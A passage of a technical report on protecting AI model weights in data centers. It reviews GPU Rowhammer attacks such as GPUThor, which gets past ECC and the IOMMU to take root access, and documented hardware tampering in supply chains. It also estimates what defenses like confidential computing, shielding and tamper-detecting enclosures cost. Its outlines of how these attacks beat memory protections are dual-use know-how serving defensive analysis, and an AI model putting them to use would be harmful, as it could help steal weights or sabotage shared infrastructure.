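In *GPUThor*, published in August 2026, the Toronto group produced thousands of times more flips than it had before on the same model of GPU. The table uses figures from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), measured on an RTX A6000 with ECC off.

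| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Works with ECC on? | Controls a host with its IOMMU on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | Not attempted |
| GeForge | 18 | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | No | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Yes |

GPUThor also produced about 73,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000, 75,000 on the A4500 and 378,000 on the A5000.

NVIDIA doesn't publish the details of its ECC, but the team's tests indicate that these cards store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This is enough to correct one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and to detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error in a fourth, correct bit, in which case the GPU flips that bit too and continues with corrupted data.

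More flips therefore make ECC much less effective. If there are *F* flips per gigabyte, spread at random over *B* blocks, then roughly

blocks with two flips = *F*² / 2*B*

A gigabyte has about 67 million blocks. At GPUHammer's rate, an attacker would expect to find one block with two flips across about 11,000 cards with as much memory as the A6000. At GPUThor's rate, the formula predicts about 12 such blocks per bank, and GPUThor reports an average of 13.

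Lin and colleagues could test GPUThor with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that gave them no way to turn it on. In four banks of the A6000, they produced 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, and one that silently corrupted data.

The detected errors are enough for sabotage. Each one stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. The team could cause about one an hour, which it estimated would take a cloud server out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. Within 18 hours, the card also registered as eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty policy.

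The team also gained root access to the host with ECC on, in two ways. After detecting an error it can't repair, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, which is long enough to complete the attack if the IOMMU is off. The silent error doesn't stop the GPU, so it allowed the attack even with the IOMMU on. That one error on one card is the evidence that GPUThor can defeat ECC and the IOMMU together. The team demonstrated root access with ECC on only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes it across four cards.

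ECC still made the attack much harder. The whole attack took about a minute on the A6000 with ECC off, but with ECC on, the team needed about four days to find suitable errors and then less than two minutes to carry out the attack. Owners of these cards have good reason to keep ECC on, but it is no longer enough to protect a machine that runs untrusted programs.

NVIDIA issued a new notice on August 21, 2026. It recommends turning on ECC and the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors, and restricting untrusted workloads, according to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, a summary of a BleepingComputer report. OSG's security advisory for research computing centers (2026) notes that the flaw has no entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, and TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reports that there was no patch. The researchers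 planned to release their code on November 15.

Monitoring corrected errors should help, because an attack normally causes a burst of them, but Lin and colleagues found that the GPU's count becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Restricting who can run programs on the GPU is more dependable, since all of these attacks require running code on it.

A lasting fix would probably require changes to the memory itself, such as counting how often each row is activated and refreshing its neighbors before their bits flip. Software could also limit the damage if, as Lin and colleagues suggest, the driver kept page tables away from users' data and checked everything it received from the GPU.

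### Data center GPUs

Large AI clusters mostly use accelerators with HBM, and there is little public evidence on whether software can flip bits in that memory. *GPUHammer* tested four banks of an A100, a data center GPU with HBM2e, and found no flips. *GPUThor* tested a gigabyte of memory on an A30, which has HBM2, and also found none. Neither study tested an H100 or any newer accelerator.

The A100 result is limited evidence because the method was weak. The same method found only 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, where GPUThor later found more than 100,000. The A30 result is stronger evidence because the team used GPUThor at every level of intensity. However, the test covered only one GPU model and a small part of its memory, and susceptibility varies from chip to chip.

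Laboratory tests also show that HBM is not immune. Researchers testing HBM2 chips without a GPU flipped bits after about 20,000 activations, more than the 12,300 for the A6000's memory but far fewer than older DDR3 chips needed. The A100 and A30 may have better built-in defenses than the A6000, or the attacks may not suit their memory. Lin and colleagues add that error correction inside the A100's memory chips could have hidden single flips.

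Memory type alone doesn't determine whether a GPU is vulnerable either. GPUThor produced no flips on the A10, L4 and L40, which are server cards with GDDR6, although the A10 belongs to the same generation as the vulnerable workstation cards. According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA's July 2025 notice indicates that GPUs from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper (including the H100) and Blackwell (including the B200) generations may be affected.

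Newer data center GPUs have some additional protection. From the A100 onward, they can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which would make it harder for one customer to crash another's work. GPUs with HBM3 also have error correction inside the memory chips. Lin and colleagues expect that three flips in one block could still get through. Other researchers have flipped bits in DDR5 memory despite similar protection, but nobody appears to have done this on HBM.

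An attacker on a cluster would also need to run their own program on the GPU, which a chatbot user normally can't do. Isolation between cloud customers reduces the risk further. NVIDIA's confidential computing gives each customer whole GPUs, and MIG gives each customer separate memory channels, so one customer's program shouldn't be able to disturb another's memory rows. *GPUBreach* lists its attack's effectiveness under both as unknown.

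Even on racks that a developer doesn't share, its own staff and software run programs. GPUBreach and GPUThor each gave an ordinary program full control of the host. If someone did the same on a data center GPU, an employee with permission to run small experiments might be able to read weights or keys that their account isn't authorized to access.

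## Documented cases of hardware tampering and inspection

The best-documented tampering outside the laboratory was by a US intelligence agency, which opened packages of network equipment being shipped to customers. Most known cases involve ordinary servers and routers, not accelerators, but they are relevant to AI clusters because accelerators reach a data center through similar factories, warehouses and trucks.

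| Stage | Leading public case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Alleged backdoors in NVIDIA's H20 | Allegation without published technical evidence |
| Server assembly | Chips allegedly added to Supermicro circuit boards | Disputed: anonymous sources against named denials |
| Shipping | Implants in network equipment | Strong: the agency's own internal account |
| Shipping | Trackers in AI server shipments | Fairly strong: several witnesses, no official confirmation |
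| Software updates | Malware from a server supplier's update site | One news investigation |

None of these cases happened during installation, repair or disposal, but installation and repair still give technicians obvious opportunities to tamper with hardware. Disposal is probably less of a risk for weights because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off. However, storage drives keep their contents, and each GPU keeps the identity key that NVIDIA burned into it.

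### Intercepted network equipment

The US National Security Agency's internal newsletter article *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), which became public in 2014, describes how the agency tampered with hardware in transit. Staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location and installed "beacon implants" that would later contact the agency. They then repackaged the equipment and sent it on to the customer. One beacon made contact after several months, and the agency used it to break further into the device and survey the network around it. The manager who wrote the article called these operations among the most productive carried out by the agency's hacking unit.

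This is strong evidence because the agency was describing its own work to its own staff. But the article doesn't specify the number of shipments or whether a beacon was an added component or altered firmware. Maass's *Core Secrets* describes further NSA documents suggesting that clandestine field agents might also intercept and alter equipment.

A photograph released with the article showed staff opening a box from Cisco, a network equipment maker. Cisco said in its *Customer Recommendations* that the article contained no information about specific Cisco products. Its chief executive still complained to President Obama, and the company shipped equipment to fake addresses to make interception harder, according to Schneier's *Entries Tagged "implants"*.

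US agencies suspected other countries of similar operations. The Intercept quotes a 2009 US intelligence estimate that Russia was able to carry out supply-chain operations and that China was "probably" doing so. The quoted passages don't describe a particular altered machine.

The NSA's beacons provided remote access and, as far as the article shows, did not measure power or radio signals. A similar device in an AI cluster could give an attacker access to keys or weights, but it would have to communicate through a network that the operator can monitor. The NSA's targets could presumably monitor their networks too, and at least one beacon still made contact.

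### Trackers in AI servers

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought were likely to be diverted to China. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, according to Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). Five other people in the server supply chain said they knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Supermicro.

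The trackers were usually in the packaging, but two of the supply-chain sources described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips in which some trackers were inside the servers. Another person had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers. Some of the larger trackers were about the size of a smartphone.

Court records add some support. In a US criminal case from the same month, an affidavit quotes a message telling one of the defendants to look carefully for a tracker on servers containing NVIDIA H200 chips. The message shows that smugglers expected trackers, but not that they found one. US customs officers have used this method before. According to a court decision, they intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport in 1985 and installed a tracking device under a search warrant.

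The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment, and Dell said it was not aware of any such government program. NVIDIA said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). That doesn't contradict Reuters' report, which says the authorities installed the trackers. One of Reuters' sources said agents sometimes install them without the manufacturer's knowledge.

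A tracker reveals where a server is but not what it computes. However, whoever put one inside a server had enough access to add something else. The resellers found the trackers because they were looking for them. A buyer who isn't looking could easily miss a smaller device attached to a circuit board.

Thieves have stolen more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit since June 2026, according to an NBC report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. In November, ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026) described another theft. The equipment never reached its buyers, so these cases are theft rather than tampering. But some of the thieves faked GPS signals, so a buyer can't rely on a truck's location record alone to rule out a detour.

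### The disputed Supermicro chips

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden malicious chips on server circuit boards made by Supermicro, a California company. According to Fortune's (2018) summary of the story, security experts hired by Amazon found the chips in 2015, as did Apple. The servers had also allegedly reached Defense Department data centers and the CIA's drone operations.

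Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report of malicious chips in servers, and US officials disputed it. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident, and was not under a gag order. It also disputed details such as Bloomberg's figure of 7,000 servers for one service, which Apple said used about 2,000. Apple's best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident, when Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a lab and concluded it was accidental. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and sources, according to Fortune.

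Supermicro then hired an outside investigations firm, which a source identified as Nardello & Co. (Menn, 2018, *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*). Supermicro (2018) told customers that the firm had tested a representative sample of boards and found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". The sample included the type of board shown in Bloomberg's article and boards bought by companies named in it.

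The letter doesn't give the number of boards tested, which matters if implants were rare. If a share *p* of all boards carries an implant and an inspector examines *n* boards chosen at random, then roughly

chance of missing every implant = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one board in 1,000 were altered, an inspector who examined 100 boards would find no altered boards about 90% of the time. The inspector would have to examine about 3,000 boards to reduce that chance to 5%. Supermicro's test is therefore good evidence against widespread tampering, but weaker evidence against tampering with a few boards meant for particular customers.

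Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021. Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, made three main claims:

- In 2010, the Defense Department found thousands of servers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that start the machines.
- In 2014, Intel discovered that Chinese hackers had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
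- In 2015, the FBI warned several companies that Chinese operatives had hidden an extra chip in one manufacturer's servers.

Only the third claim concerns added hardware. The Intel attack didn't require anyone to touch the server. According to a passage quoted in Tsai's *The Long Hack* (2021), Bloomberg now considered its 2018 story only part of a longer series of events that US officials had investigated and monitored. Supermicro said no one had told it of any such investigation. Hackett's *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* (2021) was also skeptical of Bloomberg's account.

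No one appears to have produced one of the alleged chips for outsiders to examine. Without one, on the question of whether Apple and Amazon found implants, the named companies' specific denials outweigh Bloomberg's anonymous sources. The broader claim that someone tampered with servers at a factory remains possible but unproven.

### China's questions about the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less advanced AI chip it sold in China. The regulator asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). An English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* refers to "vulnerabilities and backdoors".

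The regulator's reasons were that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to include location tracking, and that unnamed American AI experts had reportedly disclosed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. Neither is evidence that anyone had found such a function in an H20.

NVIDIA denied the allegation in a company blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a secret way to disable a chip would eventually help hackers, and compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. NVIDIA also used the post to oppose proposals in Washington to require such controls.

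Chinese authorities nonetheless discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), which cites anonymous sources. Knowing that US lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips might have been enough to make the authorities cautious, even if they had found no backdoor.

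Later evidence has made the claim about tracking more plausible. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In November 2026, US Representative Bill Foster said NVIDIA had privately told him that it could implement the tracking that the Chip Security Act, a bill he cosponsors, would require. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its industry association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

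According to Newsroom America, the bill's location checks could rely on facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Foster's account supports the view that NVIDIA could build location tracking, but it provides no evidence that the H20 contained a hidden tracker or that anyone could shut the chip down remotely.

Outsiders can't easily verify what is inside an AI chip. Even the closely studied H100 has control registers whose purpose only NVIDIA seems to know, so buyers have to rely largely on the manufacturer's word.

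### Inspection in practice

As TEE.fail showed, a server can pass attestation with an interposer attached, so finding such a device takes a physical inspection.

Manufacturers do some of the inspection themselves. In a 2018 letter, Supermicro said it tests every layer of every board, keeps its own employees at its assembly contractors, and compares boards with their design at several points. It also said no single employee or contractor has unrestricted access to a complete board design. These measures make tampering at the factory harder, but the NSA altered equipment after it left the factory.

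Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company checks its servers for tampering. During manufacturing, Apple records each server's components and photographs them at high resolution, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects if it is opened. Apple checks the server again when it reaches the data center, before putting it into service. Several teams compare data from independent sources, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process.

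A server that passes inspection receives a certificate tied to a key inside its processor, and a customer's device won't send data to a server without one. Ordinary attestation doesn't show whether a machine has passed an inspection, but the certificate does. Checking every server also avoids the risk that a random sample will miss an altered one. A 100-megawatt site would have about 10,000 compute trays, and a random check of 500 would have only a 5% chance of finding a single altered tray.

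Comparing photographs of a board with reference images can reveal an extra part but not a change inside a sealed chip, and the comparison is useful only if the reference images show an unaltered machine. Checks done before a server enters service also can't detect anything a technician adds during a later repair.

Apple (2026) published a report on its controls over the provisioning of Private Cloud Compute from May 2025 to April 2026. According to Apple, an outside auditor examined whether those controls operated effectively and met standards for security, processing integrity and confidentiality. Such an audit gives some assurance that Apple follows its own procedures, but it is not the same as taking servers apart to look for implants.

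Private Cloud Compute began on servers that Apple designed around its own chips. Once the system adds NVIDIA GPUs, Apple will have less control over manufacturing and depend more on NVIDIA's checks. According to Converge Digest, Apple has also developed a four-level security framework for cloud AI, and only the highest level includes defenses against sophisticated side-channel attacks and compromised hardware supply chains.

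Anthropic's design paper with Pattern Labs also lists altered hardware as a risk. It proposes how to build a secure system, whereas Apple describes inspections it says it carries out.

NVIDIA reportedly tightened its checks on AI servers in 2026, after investigators looked into whether Supermicro executives and employees had diverted restricted servers to China (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). The checks are aimed at smuggling, but better records of where a server has been could also help a buyer notice an unexplained delay. Those records wouldn't show whether anyone had opened the server.

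### Why unreported thefts are hard to rule out

None of the cases above is a confirmed theft of model weights through a physical side channel or an implant. This is only weak evidence that no one has tried, because many successful attempts would probably not become public.

Passive measurements leave little or no evidence, and the same is true of an interposer that the attacker has since removed. Even a victim who discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting its reputation or a continuing investigation. The NSA's interceptions became public through a leak, about four years after the agency described them in its newsletter.

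An invented example shows how little silence can change a reasonable estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that such a theft has happened, and a 10% chance that the public would know if it had. Without any public report, the estimate becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) = 18%

If the public would learn of nine in ten thefts, the same lack of public reports would reduce the estimate to about 2%. The lack of reports therefore lowers the estimate more for methods that leave hardware behind than for those that use an antenna or an operator's own power meter. It is not evidence that a theft took place in either case.

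## Measured and estimated costs of countermeasures

Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs reduces a language model's throughput by a few percent on a well-tuned machine and by more than a third on a badly tuned one. It is the one defense whose overhead researchers have measured in detail. For most others, the figures here are estimates based on how the defense works.

### Benchmarks of confidential computing

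Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran three models on an H100 and an H200 with confidential computing on and off. With it on and one request at a time, the H100's output fell by 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters, 5% for one with 14 billion, and not measurably for one with 70 billion. The H200's output fell by 9%, 6% and 2%. Users of the two smaller models waited 18 to 26% longer for the first token, but this added only 5 to 11 milliseconds.

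The result for the largest model is less reassuring than it looks because the model ran so slowly. On the H100 it produced about 2.5 tokens a second, less than half the rate that Zhu and colleagues consider necessary for smooth reading. A small fixed delay is negligible at that speed, but it might matter in a system fast enough for commercial use.

Two later studies of the H100 measured different losses. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reported a loss of 4 to 8% with a 7-billion-parameter model, which shrank with larger batches or longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reported a loss of 15% with a model of similar size and 17% with a 30-billion-parameter one. The first token took 22% and 28% longer, respectively. The second study didn't measure where the time went, so the reason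 for its larger loss is unclear.

On the newer Blackwell GPUs, software makes an even bigger difference. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential computing reduced performance by 34 to 39% with the standard version of SGLang, a program for serving language models. With patched software and a much larger model, the loss was about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight.

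*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports losses of 1 to 28% on a B300. The 1% came from a test that sent requests slowly enough to leave the GPU with spare capacity, so it is a poor guide to losses on a busy service. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1 to 7.5% on the same type of GPU, using patched software.

| Study | GPU | Parameters in the model | Requests at once | Output lost |
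|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | 8, 14 and 70 billion | 1, or as many as the GPU could handle | 0–7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200 | 8, 14 and 70 billion | 1, or as many as the GPU could handle | 1–9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 7 billion | Varied | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 7 and 30 billion | 10 or 5 new requests a second | 15–17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 8 billion | 16–64 | 34–39% |
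| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | B200 | 229 billion | 32 | 1.5–3% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 26 to 120 billion | Varied | 1–28% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 397 billion | 4–256 | 1–7.5% |

Several of these researchers have a commercial interest in the technology. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of its 14 tests reached 98%. Its table also omits the delay before the first token, which was the weakest result in the Hopper tests. Yin, who co-wrote two of the studies, works for Phala, which offers confidential computing. One of the two studies reports some of the highest losses, so commercial interest doesn't explain all the differences.

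### Why the results vary

Suppose a share *f* of a job's time goes to transfers between the host and the GPU, and encryption makes those transfers *s* times slower. If nothing else changes, the total time is multiplied by

(1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*

As a hypothetical example, if *s* is 3, a job that spends 5% of its time on transfers takes 10% longer, and one that spends 40% of its time on them takes 80% longer.

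The measurements by Yin and Wang fit this formula well. Without protection, their 27-billion-parameter model took 21.5 milliseconds per token. Six small copies to the GPU took about 0.19 milliseconds of that, or 0.9%. Confidential computing made those copies 44 times slower, so the formula predicts a 38% increase in time per token, and the measured increase was 40%.

The copies were slow because each one needs a fixed amount of setup, however little data it carries. Serving software makes many small copies because they normally take almost no time, and it runs them while the GPU calculates so that they don't add delay. Yin and Wang found that confidential mode forces them to run one after another. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the lost speed for this model.

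Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate thread so the rest of the program could continue. They report that this patch reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, close to the normal 5.48 for the 8-billion-parameter model that had lost 39%. They ran the full test on a 72-billion-parameter model, for which a fixed delay matters less, but the patch probably still accounts for most of the improvement. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes another approach, PipeLLM, which predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it in advance.

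Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting the links between GPUs. On the B200, encryption reduced the speed of those links by 10 to 18%. The effect on a language model depends on how much its GPUs communicate. They exchange large amounts of data when processing a prompt, but only small amounts when generating each new token. The slowdown was 14% for replies of 256 tokens but only about 3% for replies of 2,048 tokens, because processing the prompt took up a smaller share of the total time.

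Training involves more communication between GPUs, and on eight B200s each training step took 11 to 13% longer. With 8-bit numbers it took 24% longer, because the arithmetic was faster but the communication was not. Asad and Grunseid leave the 24% figure out of their headline range of 10 to 13%.

Those tests used one machine, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Confidential mode on the B200 also stops a GPU from sending data directly to the network card, so the data must pass through the host. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between H100 machines in confidential mode, compared with 40 without it. If a training run normally spent 5% of its time on such transfers, a figure chosen only for illustration, the formula implies that the run would take about 60% longer. This rough estimate shows why single-machine results may not hold for a whole cluster.

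Faster GPUs can increase the relative loss. The same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation-class card, and about 26% on the much faster B300. The arithmetic took less time on the B300, but the encrypted transfers didn't, so the transfers made up a larger share of the total time. NVIDIA says its newer Rubin generation performs comparably with and without encryption, but it gives no figures.

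Arithmetic inside the B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Yin and Wang attribute this to the use of a firewall, rather than encryption, to protect the HBM.

### From lost speed to money

If a machine loses a share *L* of its output, the operator needs *L* / (1 − *L*) more machines to make up for it. A 100-megawatt site, which has about 40,000 GPUs, would need about 1,240 more with a 3% loss and about 7,060 more with a 15% loss. At roughly $30,000 each, the price that Chrapek and colleagues give for an H100, the extra GPUs would cost $37 million and $212 million, respectively. These are estimates, and newer GPUs probably cost more.

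Wang and colleagues advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity. They report output drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but those figures are the extra capacity needed to make up for losses of 15% and 17%.

Energy use also depends on tuning. Confidential computing can increase energy per token, even though a GPU that is waiting for data draws less power. In Asad and Grunseid's test with standard software and 64 requests at once, power fell from 687 to 543 watts, but output fell even further, so each token used about 29% more energy. In a test where output fell only 2%, energy per token barely changed. Asad and Grunseid nevertheless conclude that confidential computing doesn't affect energy use, citing the lower power draw.

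Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of generating a million tokens on a confidential GPU and on an Intel processor using TDX. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the GPU was up to twice as expensive when handling one request at a time, but the costs were about equal at 128 requests. The result is mainly relevant to small private services, because a frontier model needs far more computing than this one. Intel supported the study.

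### Restricted sensors and separate hardware

Blocking power sensors, timers and performance counters takes no extra computation, but operators and programmers lose information they need. On the B200, confidential computing disables the usual timers and the tools that show how long each GPU program takes.

This also slowed the models down. Serving software often times several versions of a calculation and uses the fastest. In confidential mode, the usual timer can return a negative duration, which makes the software choose a slower one. NVIDIA, along with Asad and Grunseid, fixed this by using a different clock on the GPU. Programs can therefore still time their own work to some extent, so the restriction reduces timing leaks but doesn't eliminate them.

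Giving each customer separate GPUs can leave hardware unused. Hopper's multi-GPU mode gives one customer a whole eight-GPU machine, while a B300 machine can be divided into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. A customer who needs three GPUs would leave five idle on the Hopper machine and one idle in a four-GPU group on the B300. Yin and Wang ran two protected customers side by side on one B300 machine, each with two GPUs, and setting up a group took 10 to 20 seconds.

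The isolation still depends on the operator, because the host's software controls how data travels between the GPUs and a customer can't verify those routes through attestation. A developer that already uses whole racks would pay almost nothing extra for separate hardware.

### Estimated costs of other defenses

Error-correcting code (ECC) appears to store an extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. If the extra bytes come out of the usable memory, a 48-gigabyte RTX A6000 loses about 2.8 gigabytes, or 6%. Checking the data also slows programs down, mostly those that read a lot of memory.

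**Masking.** This defense hides weights from someone with a probe by splitting each one into random parts. For a weight *w* and an input *x*,

*w* = *w*₁ + *w*₂, so *w* × *x* = *w*₁ × *x* + *w*₂ × *x*

Masking randomly splits each weight into two parts, neither of which reveals the weight by itself. Using a new split each time prevents an attacker from averaging the signal. But the chip has to do two multiplications instead of one, and read twice as much data if it stores both parts. A masked layer would therefore run at about half speed at best, before counting the work of generating random numbers. Because of floating-point rounding, the two partial results also may not add up exactly to the original result.

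The chip can also shuffle its calculations, doing them in a random order. If it might use a particular weight at any of 16 moments, the signal at each moment is 16 times weaker on average. An attacker who looks at one moment then needs up to 256 times as many traces, while one who adds up all 16 moments needs only about 16 times as many. GPUs work fastest when they read memory in a regular order, so the slowdown would depend on how finely the chip shuffles its work.

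**Dummy workloads.** An operator can run meaningless calculations during quiet periods to hide changes in power use. In one test, a B200 drew 577 watts while serving 16 requests and 728 watts while serving 64. Keeping it at 728 watts would use 26% more power during the quieter periods. This would help hide a site's activity from someone with a power meter, but power can still vary rapidly around a steady average, and a probe can measure those variations.

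**Traffic padding.** Adding random text to a chatbot's messages uses very little bandwidth compared with ordinary web traffic. A service that sends a 500-token reply one token at a time and adds 100 bytes to each message would send an extra 50 kilobytes. Sending several tokens together makes the user wait slightly longer for text. At 50 tokens a second, a service that sends ten at once would update the screen every 0.2 seconds. To hide the timing of messages as well as their lengths, the service would have to send them at a fixed rate and continue with dummy messages after short replies.

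### Shielding and tamper-detecting enclosures

Engineers measure how well a shield works in decibels:

reduction in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power without shield / power with shield)

A room that blocks 60 decibels lets out only a millionth of the radio power. The signal's amplitude is proportional to the square root of its power, so it falls by a factor of 1,000, and an attacker needs a million times as many traces if the noise stays the same. Horvath and colleagues used 2 million traces to test three weights from a meter away. Behind this shield, the same test would need 2 trillion traces, which would take about 2,700 years to collect at the 2 million a day that BarraCUDA recorded.

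Radio waves can escape through gaps in a shielded room, so the builder also has to treat the doors, air vents, coolant pipes and every cable that enters. APCTech's *Electromagnetic Security for Data Centres*, a vendor page, recommends shielding and filters but gives no price. A shielded room doesn't protect against a technician inside it. Shielding each rack would help more, but technicians would have to open the shield for repairs.

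Where land is cheap, a controlled zone around the building is an alternative. The 200-foot zone in the old US rules would cover about 3.6 hectares around a building 100 meters square, more than three times the area of the building. The zone would keep out an attacker carrying a receiver in a backpack.

A tamper-detecting enclosure protects against people who can reach the hardware. One design surrounds the circuit board with a mesh of fine wires. If someone cuts or drills through the mesh, a sensor detects the change and the device erases its keys. This could stop an attacker from installing an interposer, provided the sensor keeps working when the power is off. A simpler version, like the switch in Apple's servers, only records that someone has opened the case.

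Cooling makes it difficult to seal an AI server against tampering. In NVIDIA's B300 test, each GPU could draw up to 1,100 watts, so eight of them can produce almost 9 kilowatts of heat. The enclosure has to let coolant and cables through without giving an attacker a way in. Every repair also breaks the seal, and a trusted person then has to inspect the machine and restore its keys.

False alarms could be another major drawback. A 100-megawatt site has about 10,000 compute trays. At a hypothetical rate of one false alarm per tray every ten years, the site would have about three a day. Each could interrupt a training run that depends on the tray. The operator might then make the sensors less sensitive, which would also make real tampering harder to detect.

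An enclosure doesn't protect a customer from an operator who holds the reset keys. One response is to make the chip itself resist tampering. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, describes a research project on chips that regenerate keys from tiny variations in their silicon. Probing a chip tends to destroy these variations. That project alone is expected to take four years, and the wider effort to build open, inspectable TEE hardware will cost millions of dollars.

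Such hardware may also be very slow. *Trustless TEE update. August 24* gives rough guesses that removing the cache could make a processor 200 times slower, and that using an older open manufacturing process could slow it by another 100 to 1,000 times. It says nobody had checked these numbers. If they are right, an early version might guard keys but would be far too slow to run a large model.

### Why freshness is hard to provide for a terabyte

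Freshness needs an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte piece of memory, plus some way to protect the counters. One method arranges them in a tree. Each group of eight counters gets a counter of its own, each group of eight of those gets another, and so on up to a single counter inside the processor. The extra memory needed is

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

or about 143 gigabytes for each terabyte.

The added delay is a bigger problem. To check a piece of data, the processor has to follow the data's counters up the tree until it reaches one already in its cache. In a hypothetical design with 5 megabytes of cache for counters, each check could require two extra memory reads when protecting 512 megabytes and five when protecting a terabyte. Each write also has to update the counters above the data.

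A Rubin GPU reads up to 22 terabytes a second from HBM, so checking the data in 64-byte pieces would take up to about 340 billion checks a second. Weights don't change while a model is serving users, so one version number could cover all of them, though the chip would still have to check that nobody had altered the data. This would work less well in training, which changes the weights constantly.

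Intel's early version of SGX had this kind of protection, but for much less memory. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay on a forum run by the blockchain company Flashbots, argues that chipmakers could have kept it but saw little demand for such strong security. That is plausible, since most cloud customers trusted the operator's guards, and the protection would have slowed their workloads too. Developers with valuable weights might be more willing to accept the slowdown, but someone would still have to design the chip.

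An update can't add freshness checks to existing processors because fixed circuits encrypt the memory. Those circuits would need new logic to check the integrity tree and new space to store counters.

### Location checks and approved machines

If a chip can't detect a physical attack, a customer can at least ask where it is. In one kind of location check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

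maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. Someone can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make a signal travel faster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine measurements from several servers to estimate the chip's location.

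According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the method needs a network of trusted servers near major data centers and, for automatic checks, a firmware update to the chips. It could support the Chip Security Act, which a US House committee approved unanimously in March 2026. The method may be able to show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it can't distinguish a guarded data center from a workshop in the same city. It also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret, because anyone with a stolen key could answer from the expected location.

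A list of approved machines addresses the workshop problem more directly. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use the name Proof of Cloud for any cryptographic proof that a machine belongs to a known data center operator. They compare two methods:

- In Intel's method, the operator signs an identifier for each processor it owns. The processor includes the identifier in its attestation reports, and the customer checks that the two match.
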